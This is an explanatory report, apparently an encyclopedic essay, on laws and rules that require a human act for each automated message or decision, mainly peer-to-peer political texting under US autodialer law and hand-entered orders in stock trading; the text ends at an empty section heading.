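# Laws and rules that require a human act for each automated message or decision

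## What these rules require and how their effect can be measured

A per-action rule forbids an automated process from taking a step until a person has done a specified act for that single step. One example is a rule that a person must press send for every message in peer-to-peer texting, a kind of bulk texting that American political campaigns use. The software takes the next name from a list and fills in the message and phone number, but the message goes out only when the person presses send. Other per-action rules require a trader to type each order, a doctor to sign each denial of insurance cover, a commander to approve each strike, or a user to allow each command that an AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself) is about to run.

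Governments have adopted many similar requirements. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law places people inside automated decisions, cites Ben Green's count of more than forty policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green objects that these policies rest on an unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

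A per-action rule differs from other kinds of human oversight because messages stop going out when the person stops acting. Suppose the campaign has 50,000 messages to send. With other kinds of oversight, a manager could read the template and the list once and approve the plan for the whole batch, a supervisor could watch the messages go out and press a button to stop them, or an auditor could read one message in ten the following week. After the manager's approval, the whole batch would go out without further action from the manager or any action from the supervisor or auditor.

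Auditing a sample of decisions and approving each decision individually miss different problems. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, discusses audit by sample. Reviewers of a sample see a decision only after it has taken effect, and errors in cases outside the sample may go unnoticed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from systemic oversight, in which someone follows the system's behaviour over many cases. Unfair treatment of a group may show up only when many cases are compared, so someone who approves cases one at a time can judge each one sensibly and still miss it.

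### Purposes

Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who add a person to an automated process rarely say what that person should accomplish. They list nine possible roles, some of which, such as preserving jobs, have nothing to do with better decisions. Five purposes matter most for rules that require one human act per case.

A rule can limit the number of actions by making each one take somebody's time, even if that person exercises no judgment. Crootof and colleagues call this a friction role. Search warrants are an example from outside automation. An American police officer generally needs a judge's approval for each search of a home. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that this inconvenience was useful in itself, because the time and energy it took to apply discouraged officers who were not fairly sure of their grounds. Well over half the states now have systems that let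 officers apply from anywhere with a phone signal and judges answer on a screen, so applying takes much less time and effort, though a judge must still approve each warrant.

A rule can also aim at a judgement on the case, which takes much more than pressing a button. Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result, and sometimes does reach one. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support, and client advisors had the power to override it. According to the EDPS, the advisors had excessive workloads and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared tax records with what welfare recipients had reported, staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices.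 Performance targets rewarded the number of notices, and many employees rubber-stamped them, approving case after case without proper review.

Other rules are meant to make someone accountable for the result. A signature identifies a person whom anyone harmed can complain about, even if the signer gave the case little thought. A rule may instead protect slower competitors from faster machines. Crootof and colleagues observe that a regulator could reduce high-frequency trading firms' speed advantage by requiring human approval of individual trades.

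Finally, the human act can determine which activities a law covers. Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports a health professional's decision and lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations generally falls outside the Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices. Duke University's team worked closely with regulators to ensure that Sepsis Watch, its sepsis alert system, qualified as decision support. As Crootof and colleagues point out, the exemption depends on the designer's intention, so software can qualify even if it could work without a clinician.

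A rule can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Requiring a volunteer to press send for each message may limit a campaign to a few thousand messages a day, even if no volunteer reads them. Requiring a doctor to sign each denial may show who is answerable for it without slowing the insurer or changing any outcomes. Arguments about whether a rule "works" often go wrong because one side is thinking about volume and the other about human judgement.

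### Throughput and cost

The strength of the throttle is a matter of arithmetic:

actions per hour = people × 3,600 ÷ seconds per act

If a rule requires only that a person press send, the person can comply by spending either 60 seconds or 1.2 seconds on each message. The slower pace produces 60 messages an hour and the faster one 3,000. At a wage of $15 an hour, labour costs 25 cents a message at the slower pace and half a cent at the faster one. Messaging a list of 100,000 voters would take about 1,670 hours and cost $25,000 at the slower pace, compared with about 33 hours and $500 at the faster one.

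An organisation that wants more volume can hire people or shorten the required act, and shortening it is usually far cheaper. Pre-written text, a button within easy reach and automatic loading of the next case all save seconds. Cutting the act from 60 seconds to 1.2 increases output as much as employing fifty times as many workers. A rule that specifies the act but not its length therefore sets no lasting limit on volume, because the limit rises whenever somebody improves the interface.

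The same arithmetic shows where a per-action rule becomes impossible to staff. Crootof and colleagues cite a figure that users uploaded more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute in early 2020. If a person had to watch each video at normal speed before it appeared, the company would need 30,000 people watching at all times. Automated systems flagged about 5.7 million of the 6.1 million videos that YouTube removed for breaking its guidelines in the first three months of that year.

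### Seconds per act, approval rate and catch rate

The number of seconds a person spends on each act also helps show whether they judged anything, and computers routinely record it. In *Unwarranted Warrants?*, de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) studied how American judges review applications for search warrants. Their data covered more than 33,000 applications over three years, according to UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026), and included digital timestamps from Utah's statewide electronic warrant platform, according to a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell. De Figueiredo and colleagues found that the median review took three minutes and that judges approved one warrant in ten within 60 seconds of opening it.

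A very short review time can show that nobody read a document. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs eight minutes for 2,000 words. A long review time is much weaker evidence that someone did read it, since the person may have left the document open while doing something else. The minimum plausible time also depends on the task. The EDPS notes that confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence. De Figueiredo and colleagues took the length and complexity of warrants into account, and their analysis suggests that judges approved many without reading them carefully or in full.

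The approval rate is the share of presented cases that the person approves. In the warrant study, 98% of reviews eventually ended in approval, over 93% of them at the first submission. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Such figures alone are very weak evidence of rubber-stamping, because careful and careless reviewers can have the same approval rate. Suppose 30 of 1,000 cases are bad. A perfect reviewer stops those 30 and approves the other 970, or 97%. A careless reviewer who stops 30 good cases and lets every bad one through also approves 97%, as does one who stops 30 cases at random and catches about one bad case on average. The judges' 98% could mean that police bring only well-founded applications, so the review times are stronger evidence of rubber-stamping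 by the judges.

What separates these reviewers is the catch rate, the share of the wrong or dangerous cases that the person stops. It is 100% for the perfect reviewer, zero for the careless one and about 3% for the random one. The catch rate needs a companion figure, however, because a person who refuses everything also catches everything. Signal detection theory, which *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) applies to people working with automated classifiers, deals with this by treating the ability to tell good cases from bad ones separately from the tendency to favour one answer. The usual measure of the ability is

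d′ = z(catch rate) − z(share of good cases stopped)

where z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. A reviewer who stops 24 of the 30 bad cases and 97 of the 970 good ones has a catch rate of 80%, stops 10% of the good cases, and scores a d′ of about 2.1. This reviewer approves 88% of everything. Another who tosses a coin for each case approves about half, looks much more independent, and has a d′ of zero.

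Catch rates are harder to obtain than the other two figures because the approval log does not show which cases were bad. One solution is to plant bad cases. Airport X-ray systems do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts realistic but fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends planting such anomalies where they can do no harm and auditing a fixed share of the logs. It also suggests tracking the error detection rate, the operator's average reaction time and the frequency of overrides, though the last is a doubtful target because a reviewer who decided by coin toss would also override often.

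Even a high catch rate can leave many errors if the automated system makes enough of them. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. A later audit found that 93% of the accusations it made without human involvement were wrong, as were 44% of those in which a human reviewer took part. If the two groups of cases were alike and the reviewers let every sound accusation through, 7 of every 100 accusations would be sound. The reviewers would have had to stop about 87 of the 93 false ones, a catch rate of roughly 94%, to bring the error rate down to 44%. The groups were probably not alike, so the 94% is only an illustration, but it explains why the EDPS says that an automated system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into use until its makers have fixed it.

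### Automation bias and misplaced blame

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. It leads to errors of omission, when a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag, and errors of commission, when a person follows wrong advice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, reports the bias in novices and experts, in individuals and teams, and concludes that training and instructions do not prevent it. The EDPS is somewhat more hopeful and cites research in which direct exposure to a system's failures during training reduced the bias. Some deference is rational. In the signal detection model, a person working with an informative system does best by accepting a case as a true signal more readily when the system has raised an alert. Deference becomes a problem when it exceeds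 what the machine's accuracy justifies. Wagner, in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls the extreme case "quasi-automation", the inclusion of people as a basic rubber-stamping mechanism. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires overseers to remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Crootof and colleagues had objected to the 2021 draft of that provision because it gave no guidance on how to achieve this.

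A person who cannot really influence an outcome may still be blamed for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that here the human takes the damage and the technological system is protected. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank. The operators inferred the level from another tank, were misled, and shut off pumps that the reactor needed. Newspapers blamed human error. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said that Uber was likely not at fault and left open charges against the safety driver, although the software had misrecognised the pedestrian and the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled. Elish does not think the operator is always blamed.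 When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, its operators could not see the malfunction, and blame settled on the manufacturer after months of inquiry. Elish is writing more about public perception of fault than about legal liability, but a per-action rule makes it easier to blame the wrong party because it produces a record of a named person's consent to every step. Crootof and colleagues would hold the person responsible if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision, and someone who approves a case every 1.2 seconds does not have the time.

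## Peer-to-peer texting under United States autodialer law

American campaigns have a person press send for each text because of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA). The Act makes it unlawful to call a mobile phone with an autodialer, or with an artificial or prerecorded voice, unless the recipient has given prior express consent or the call is an emergency. It defines an autodialer as equipment with the capacity to "store or produce telephone numbers to be called ...", and to dial them. Lawyers argued for years about whether the phrase "using a random or sequential number generator" applies to both "store" and "produce" or only to "produce".

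Recipients can sue for $500 per unlawful call or text, or for their actual loss if it is greater, and a court can triple the award if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully. A campaign that sent 100,000 unlawful texts would risk $50 million, or $150 million if a court tripled the award. Consent removes the risk, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes the rules under the Act, treats people who knowingly give out a number for some purpose as having agreed to calls for that purpose. A campaign that takes its numbers from a voter file often has no such agreement, so it needs equipment that is not an autodialer.

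Congress passed the Act a year before anyone sent a text message. The FCC extended the autodialer restriction to texts in 2003, and in 2009 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that a text counts as a call.

### The test of human intervention

In 1991 Congress was worried about machines that dialled numbers at random or in sequence, which could reach emergency lines or tie up every line in an office. Call centres later moved to predictive dialers, which work through a stored list of customers or debtors and time each call so that an employee is free when somebody answers. In 2003 the FCC ruled that predictive dialers were autodialers too, because they kept the basic function of such equipment, the capacity to "dial numbers without human intervention". Under that wording, which does not appear in the statute, manufacturers could design systems that seemed to fall outside the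 law because they could not dial until a person acted.

Click-to-call products put a number on an employee's screen and dialled it when the employee clicked. Some call centres had some staff only click and others talk to whoever answered. Peer-to-peer texting applied the same design to text messages. Kory Langhofer, an Arizona elections lawyer, told a television station in 2018 that it was "fair to say that the apps were created to get around the laws" against automatic texts.

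Courts disagreed about whether a call was autodialed if a person clicked to place it. *Notice of Ex Parte Presentation* (2019), which the National Consumer Law Center and six other consumer groups filed with the FCC, cites two conflicting decisions by federal courts in Wisconsin. In 2013 one court held that it did not matter whether employees had used a click-by-click mode, because the same system could also run as a predictive dialer. The parties later had that decision vacated as part of an agreement. In 2017 another court held that calls made by clicking a number on a screen were not autodialed, even if the system could also have dialed by itself.

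The appeals courts split as well. In January 2020, in *Glasser v. Hilton Grand Vacations*, the Eleventh Circuit held that a sales-call system was not an autodialer, partly because an employee had to launch each call. That April, in *Duran v. La Boom Disco*, a case about a nightclub's promotional texts, the Second Circuit held that clicking send is not dialling. The judges reasoned that a person who clicks send instructs a system to dial and is "one step removed" from the dialling. They also reasoned that if clicking counted as dialling, any machine with an on switch would fall outside the law. However, the nightclub's programs could text a whole list with one click, so the case left room to argue that one click for each number is different.

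### One sending session

An organiser uploads a list of voters and writes a template, and volunteers join through a link. The *Texter Training Guide* for Spoke, an open-source texting platform, tells volunteers to read their team's instructions and then press a button to request a batch of texts. Team leaders set the maximum batch size. The volunteer then presses send for each text.

How much the volunteer decides is disputed. The P2P Alliance, a coalition of companies and organisations that provide or use these services, told the FCC that senders could use a prepared script, change it or write their own message. NCLC replied that the volunteer appeared to have no say over the words, the timing or who was on the list. The two descriptions may fit different platforms, or the same platform under different organisers. Either way, a volunteer trying to get through a batch has little reason to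 rewrite a prepared message.

Most recipients never answer. When someone does, the volunteer reads the reply, records what the voter said and decides what to send back. The Kentucky Democrats explain in *Peer to Peer (P2P) Texting with Hustle* that volunteers mark each reply with tags and survey answers, which then go into Votebuilder, the party's voter database. Software now does part of this work. CallHub, a texting company, advertises branching scripts that show volunteers "the right reply for every voter response" and a filter that handles abusive messages automatically. If a voter types "stop", many systems immediately send a confirmation without anyone pressing a button.

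### The P2P Alliance ruling of June 2020

The P2P Alliance asked the FCC in May 2018 to declare that its members' texts fell outside the Act's restrictions. The Republican National Committee, the civil rights organisation NAACP and Vote.org, which promotes voter registration, supported the request. Matt Tucker, a private citizen, opposed it and calculated that one employee pressing a key could send 30,000 messages an hour.

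The FCC's Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau answered the Alliance's petition on 25 June 2020 in *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2020). The bureau's chief issued the ruling under delegated authority, without a vote by the commissioners. The bureau ruled that a platform is not an autodialer if it cannot send a text without "a person actively and affirmatively manually dialing each one". It granted the petition only to the extent that the Alliance's platforms worked this way. It did not clear any particular platform, because the record lacked enough facts to show whether any of them worked as the Alliance claimed.

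Volume did not matter under this test. The bureau wrote in one paragraph that sending texts to a large number of people was "not probative" of whether the equipment was an autodialer, and in another that it was "not determinative". The difference matters because a court should ignore volume if it is not probative, but can still take it as a sign that a machine is doing the dialling if it is only not determinative.

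The bureau did not define manual dialling. Raney, in *FCC Decision On P2P Texting Analysis*, written for the American Association of Political Consultants, asked whether it meant one click or all ten digits and concluded that one click was enough, because the FCC had exempted speed dialling in 1992. The precedent is weaker than Raney suggested. According to the bureau, the FCC exempted speed dialling because the numbers were not random or sequential, a reason unrelated to how many keys a person presses. A headline in the National Law Review's *HUGE TCPA NEWS* described the ruling as covering platforms that required "manual number entry", which, read literally, would exclude any product that fills in the number for the sender. The texting industry followed Raney's reading. Options exchanges had a similar dispute over single keystrokes.

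### The consumer groups' objection

NCLC argued in 2019 that the human involvement was "so vanishingly small as to be meaningless" and that its purpose was to evade the Act. It warned that telemarketers would switch to peer-to-peer systems if the FCC accepted this involvement as sufficient. The bureau answered that Congress had restricted only calls made with an autodialer or an artificial or prerecorded voice, so a caller who used neither was by definition not evading the Act.

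In July 2020, six consumer groups asked the full commission to overturn the ruling. In NCLC's *Application for Review of Action Taken Pursuant to Delegated Authority* (2020), they objected that the bureau had not mentioned *Duran*, which was decided more than two months before the ruling. They also quoted Senator Hollings, who had told Congress in 1991 that the FCC would have flexibility to deal with future technologies.

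Their best legal argument was that Congress required consent for any call made using an autodialer and defined an autodialer by its "capacity". On that reading, a platform that could send in bulk would need consent for every message, including those that a volunteer sent one at a time. NCLC had added a practical reason in 2019, which was that the recipient of a text cannot prove which function of the sender's system produced it. The groups had weaker evidence that peer-to-peer platforms had this capacity. They pointed to the automatic confirmations sent after a recipient texts "stop", which prove that the systems can send some messages without a person, but replying to a phone that has just sent a message is a much more limited ability than working through a list of strangers.

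The National Law Review's *FCC Bureau's P2P Declaratory Ruling "Appealed"* (2020) pointed out that the FCC had no deadline for deciding the appeal, and that the consumer groups could not go to court until they had asked the full commission for review. The appeal sat undecided for almost six years. In October 2025 the FCC announced that it would dismiss 13 old petitions unless the petitioners objected. The consumer groups did not object, and on 12 May 2026 the bureau dismissed their appeal with prejudice, which bars them from bringing it again. According to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Dismisses Eleven Petitions for Reconsideration* (2026), the bureau believed the requests had become moot or outdated. Three other petitioners swore that they had never received the notice by post, and the bureau reinstated their appeals that August in *Rules and Regulations Implementing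 the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026). The appeal about peer-to-peer texting was not among them, so the bureau's ruling stands without the commissioners having considered whether it was right.

### Facebook v. Duguid

By then the ruling mattered much less, because the Supreme Court had narrowed the definition of an autodialer in *Facebook v. Duguid* on 1 April 2021. Noah Duguid had received texts warning him of a login to his Facebook account, although he didn't have one. Facebook's system stored phone numbers in a database and, after a login from an unfamiliar device, texted the relevant number without an employee pressing anything.

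The Court held unanimously that the words "using a random or sequential number generator" applied to both "store" and "produce". An autodialer must therefore use such a generator either to store numbers or to produce them, and Facebook's equipment did neither. Duguid had argued that the words applied only to "produce", so equipment that merely stored numbers and dialled them was an autodialer. The Court observed that this reading would make an ordinary smartphone an autodialer, since it stores numbers and can dial them.

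Duguid had also suggested using human intervention to distinguish autodialers from ordinary phones. The Court declined because every device needs some human action, if only to program it, and the justices did not want to draw a line around "how much automation is too much". Their decision did not rely on the human intervention test, which the texting companies had built their products around and the bureau had applied nine months earlier.

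A campaign texting from a voter file already has its numbers, so it doesn't need a number generator. After *Duguid*, its equipment is generally outside the federal definition of an autodialer, whether a volunteer presses send 50,000 times or the software sends the whole batch at once. Some plaintiffs argued that the definition still covered software that used a random number generator to choose the order of a stored list. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in 2022 and the Second Circuit did so in 2024. Both courts had read the definition broadly before *Duguid*, but they now required the equipment to generate the telephone numbers themselves. *FCC DISMISSES 11 TCPA-related PETITIONS* (2026), a post on TCPAWorld, a blog by lawyers who defend companies in these suits, described the rules at stake in the consumer groups' appeal as "largely overshadowed" by *Duguid*. Vendors' products also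 suggest this. CallHub, for example, now invites campaigns to run peer-to-peer and mass texting from one platform.

Requiring a person to click to send each message still gives a company some legal protection. The company can rely on both *Duguid* and the bureau's ruling, and a plaintiff would have to defeat both arguments.

### Deference to the FCC, and whether a text is a call

The second of those defences weakened in June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*. The case concerned unsolicited faxes, which the TCPA also restricts. Many trial judges had believed that a federal law on the review of agency orders required them to accept the FCC's interpretation of the TCPA. The Court held, six to three, that it did not, and that a trial judge in a private lawsuit must interpret the statute independently while giving the agency's view appropriate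 respect. A judge who thinks that pressing send for a prepared text is not manual dialling can now rule that way, although *Duguid* would usually still protect the sender.

*McLaughlin* also reopened the FCC's 2003 decision that the Act covers texts. Within months, some trial judges held that a text is not a "call" or a "telephone call" in the sense Congress used in 1991. *TCPA Tracker* (2026) reports two more such decisions in the spring of 2026, from the Northern District of Georgia and the Middle District of Florida. Other judges disagree, and in June 2026 TCPAWorld reported another decision that texts are calls and described the position as a stalemate. Much of this litigation concerns the Act's separate do-not-call rules for telemarketing, so its effect on the autodialer provision is uncertain. If courts also applied the narrower reading to that provision, it would not require consent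 for a text, however the sender produced it.

The FCC has heard the same argument in a proceeding where it asked which of its rules to remove. The Institute for Free Speech's *Comment In re Delete, Delete, Delete* (2025) urged the agency to reconsider applying to texts the restrictions that Congress had imposed on voice calls. NCLC (2025) defended the coverage of texts in the same proceeding. The FCC has shown no sign of dropping that coverage. Its *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order from September on how people can withdraw consent, still defines a robocall to include a text sent with an autodialer.

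### State laws

Several states responded to *Duguid* by adopting their own autodialer definitions, which do not mention number generators. Florida's law took effect in July 2021, three months after the decision. It required prior express written consent for sales calls and texts made with "an automated system for the selection or dialing of telephone numbers", and it let recipients sue for $500 a message, or up to $1,500 for a wilful breach.

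Florida's law originally covered the automated "selection or dialing" of numbers, so a person's click was almost no defence. A peer-to-peer platform selects the next number from a list automatically, and would meet that definition even if a court accepted that the person dials. Many lawsuits followed, and in May 2023 Florida's legislature changed "or" to "and". A sender can now argue that its system selects but a person dials, which brings back the question that the Supreme Court had declined to answer. The amendment also required recipients of unwanted sales texts to reply "stop" and wait 15 days before suing. Oklahoma's law of 2022 and Maryland's, in force since 2024, still use "or".

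A retailer that texts customers in several states therefore has reason to have a person press send for each message, although in Oklahoma or Maryland this may not exempt the texts from the state's autodialer law. A political campaign has much less reason to do so, because these state laws cover attempts to sell goods or services.

### The Shields petition

On 21 May 2026, nine days after the bureau dismissed the consumer groups' appeal, Joe Shields petitioned the FCC for a declaration that would contradict the bureau's 2020 ruling. He asked it to declare that a peer-to-peer system is an autodialer if it uses "a perfunctory human being for the sole purpose of clicking" a send or similarly named button to transmit thousands of texts an hour. His wording includes two factors that the bureau had left out: the volume of messages and whether the person does anything besides click.

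The bureau invited comments on 4 September in the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026, DA 26-940). Comments were due by 5 October and replies by 19 October. The notice also covers a petition in which Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asks the FCC to let callers use an artificial or prerecorded voice, including an AI-generated one, for non-commercial political calls to mobile phones without prior consent.

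Club for Growth's request drew nearly all the public attention. Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, written for NCLC, warned of deepfakes imitating recognisable voices. AP's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reported that callers would have to let people opt out and could call one person no more than three times in 30 days. The story quoted Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three commissioners, who predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation", but it did not mention Shields. The privacy group EPIC asked the FCC in reply comments to deny Club for Growth's petition in full. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) still listed that petition as pending on 20 October, and the FCC does not appear to have ruled on either petition by early December.

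A victory for Shields might change little. The FCC can interpret the statutory definition of an autodialer but cannot remove its requirement for a number generator, and the platforms he describes send to lists. If the agency still ruled for him, trial judges could disagree under *McLaughlin*. His petition would have been much stronger in 2020, when the Second and Ninth Circuits still treated a system that dialled from a stored list as an autodialer.

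### How much the click slowed campaigns

In 2019 and 2020, NCLC collected the sending speeds that texting companies advertised on their websites. RumbleUp promised 3,000 texts an hour for each sender, CallHub 1,500 an hour and GetThru 200 a minute. Twilio's *Voting In The Inbox* attributes 15 million texts to Bernie Sanders's presidential primary campaign, which used a platform called Hustle to reach 6 million people. The table shows how long people would have to spend clicking to send 15 million texts at the advertised rates.

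| Advertised by | Texts an hour | Seconds a text | Hours of clicking for 15 million texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GetThru | 12,000 | 0.3 | 1,250 |
| RumbleUp | 3,000 | 1.2 | 5,000 |
| CallHub | 1,500 | 2.4 | 10,000 |

These are sales claims, and few people could keep up three presses a second for long. But even at the slowest rate, a campaign would need only 1,000 volunteers giving ten hours each, which a national campaign can find. Hustle reported more than 475 million texts in 2020 for over 1,500 campaigns, 31 state parties and other clients. At 3,000 an hour, sending them would take about 158,000 hours, or roughly 80 people working full time for a year. Requiring a click did not keep political texting small, though nobody has established how much larger it would have been otherwise. The requirement may have limited a town council candidate with two volunteers but not a presidential campaign.

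The labour of sending a text can also cost less than the text itself. In a 2026 promotion for organisations other than political campaigns, Hustle charged 1.5 cents for each outgoing segment of text. At RumbleUp's sending rate, a sender paid $15 an hour costs a third of that per message, and a volunteer costs nothing. Message fees would therefore limit a campaign with a fixed budget more than the cost of clicking would.

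Answering replies takes volunteers much longer than pressing send. Aaron Mak, writing in Slate in 2019, described volunteers "repeatedly mashing on the send button" to contact up to 1,000 voters a day. At RumbleUp's rate, sending 1,000 texts would take 20 minutes. According to Twilio, 28% of the people the Sanders campaign contacted responded (the same page advertises a 90% response rate for texts on the platform, which is hard to reconcile with that figure). If 280 of 1,000 voters reply and each conversation takes a minute, the volunteer spends more than four and a half hours on them. Campaigns want these conversations, and no autodialer rule requires a person to conduct them. The conversations probably limited the number of voters each volunteer could contact more than the required click did.

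There is even less evidence that the click works as oversight. A volunteer might notice that a template has the wrong polling date or an empty name field, and stop. No published figures show how often this happens, and at 1.2 seconds a text, the volunteer barely has time to read the name. One person checking the template before the session would catch the wrong date for every recipient at once.

### The carriers' limits

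Mobile carriers applied the same rules whether or not a person clicked to send each text. In 2019 their trade association, CTIA, divided texts into those between consumers and those from businesses and other organisations. It put political campaigns and anyone else sending repetitive messages to many people in the second group. According to NCLC's appeal, carriers let senders use their bulk-texting channels only if they agreed to the rules for that group, which required the recipient's consent. The same senders were telling the FCC that federal law did not require consent, because a person dialled each number. CTIA also cited a poll suggesting that 74% of Republicans and 67% of Democrats regarded political texts as a nuisance or spam.

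Since 2021 the carriers have run a registration system for texts that organisations send from ordinary ten-digit numbers (10DLC). Senders identify themselves and describe their messages, and carriers can slow or block traffic from those that do not register. Political groups can prove their identity through a service called Campaign Verify. CallHub now offers to handle registration and verification for its customers.

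Registration also brought limits on volume. When the system began, T-Mobile set daily limits on texts to its subscribers, ranging from 2,000 for businesses with the lowest trust scores to 200,000 for those with the highest. A volunteer sending 3,000 texts an hour would reach the lower limit in 40 minutes, and nine volunteers could reach the higher one in an eight-hour day. Adding volunteers or making each click faster would not raise either limit. The carrier can also lower the limit for a sender that attracts complaints, whereas the click requires the same effort from scrupulous and fraudulent campaigns.

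However, carriers have their own commercial interests, and a campaign that thinks a carrier has unfairly blocked its messages has no statute like the TCPA to rely on. Responsible Enterprises Against Consumer Harassment, an industry group, has asked the FCC to limit or ban call blocking by carriers, and that petition was still open in May 2026.

### When an AI system writes the text or presses send

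The bureau's 2020 test concerns who dials, so it would apply in the same way if an AI system read each voter's reply and drafted an answer, and a volunteer only pressed send. The Alliance had presented the sender's freedom to edit messages as a feature of its platforms, but the bureau did not make it a condition. AI drafting would remove most of the work that kept a volunteer to about 1,000 voters a day. The volunteer would then be sending statements about a candidate's policies that nobody in the campaign had written, with little time to check them.

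If the AI system also presses send, the platform loses the protection of the bureau's ruling, which requires "a person", but keeps the protection of *Duguid* as long as the numbers come from a list. Under Florida's law, the sender would need written consent for sales texts if software both selected and dialled the numbers. A company that had a person press send could at least argue that it did not need that consent.

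No court seems to have settled whether an AI agent has the "capacity" that makes equipment an autodialer. An agent that can write and run programs could produce a list of sequential phone numbers and text them all, even if its operator only ever gives it a voter file. In *ACA International v. FCC* (2018), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an FCC interpretation that counted equipment as an autodialer because of functions someone could add later, since every smartphone would have qualified. Such an agent is a harder case because it could acquire the function without anyone adding software.

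The Act is stricter about calls that use artificial or prerecorded voices, which it restricts even when a person dials by hand. The FCC confirmed in February 2024 that this covers AI-generated voices, after a robocall imitating President Biden told New Hampshire voters to stay away from the primary. A campaign may therefore text a stranger an AI-written message without asking first, but it needs consent to call that person's mobile phone and have an AI voice read the same message. Club for Growth's petition would remove that difference for political calls. The AP reported that the waiver could also let campaigns use language models to hold live conversations with voters. Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* describes a bill in Congress that would authorize standards for systems that send AI-generated voice messages.

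## Stock and options trading: from hand-typed orders to automatic limits

Exchanges required people to enter some orders by hand decades before campaigns had volunteers press send for each text. The best documented of these rules protected slower traders from faster ones, and the exchanges dropped them within five years. American and European regulators now rely mainly on pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that can stop or flag an order before it reaches the market, whether a person or a program produced it.

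### The typing machine

Thomas Peterffy, a Hungarian-born trader, began using computers in the 1970s to work out when options were too cheap or too expensive. An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell something, usually shares, at a fixed price by a certain date. In 1977 people still traded options by shouting in a pit. Nasdaq, a stock market with no trading floor, was more promising for automation because traders there typed their orders into a terminal. According to NHPR's *A Father Of High-Speed Trading Thinks We Should Slow Down*, Peterffy and his engineers hacked into a Nasdaq terminal in 1987 and wired it to their own computer, which then traded without anyone typing.

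The firm traded so much that a senior Nasdaq official came to see how it was done, and found one terminal attached to a computer. Peterffy described what happened next to Kestenbaum in *'We Built A Robot That Types'*. The official said he didn't think this was allowed. After checking at his office, he called to say that all orders had to come through the keyboard and gave the firm a week to comply. The engineers built a machine with rubber fingers that pressed the keys, very fast on active days, and this satisfied Nasdaq's rules.

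The story comes from Peterffy himself, and neither account quotes the Nasdaq rule, so the rule's purpose is uncertain. The official also objected to cutting wires, which suggests that Nasdaq may only have wanted to stop customers from tampering with its terminals. In that case the machine complied fully. If Nasdaq wanted a person involved in every order, the machine defeated that purpose, because the rule required a keyboard but apparently didn't specify who or what had to press the keys. Unlike a texting platform, which still needs a volunteer to click, Peterffy's firm needed nobody to enter orders. Pressing keys must have slowed the computer a little, but neither account gives the number of orders it placed before or after the change.

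In the 1990s exchanges began to let firms connect their computers directly.

### NYSE Rule 80A

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 22.6%. Many people blamed program trading, in which a firm trades a basket of shares at once. One form, index arbitrage, exploits gaps between the price of a futures contract on an index and the prices of the shares in that index. If the future is cheaper, the firm buys it and sells the shares. Firms sent these share orders through DOT, the New York Stock Exchange's automated system, which delivered each order to the place on the trading floor where that share traded.

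In 1988 the exchange introduced Rule 80A, which barred index arbitrage orders from the automated system once the Dow had moved 50 points from the previous day's close. Firms could still make the same trades, but brokers had to carry the orders across the floor by hand. Selling every stock in the S&P 500 this way took hundreds of separate deliveries. This work limited how much a firm could sell in a falling market, but it gave brokers no reason to reconsider the trades.

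Later versions of Rule 80A did not require manual work. Under the "sidecar" provision, introduced in October 1988, a 12-point fall in the S&P 500 future sent program traders' market orders into a separate file for five minutes. From 1990, after a 50-point fall in the Dow, firms could make arbitrage sales only if the share's last price change had been upward. As share prices rose, much smaller percentage falls were enough to trigger this limit. Fifty points was about 2.5% of the Dow in 1988 but only about 0.5% in early 1999, when the exchange changed the trigger to 2%. It abolished the rule in November 2007.

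### Manual input on the options exchanges

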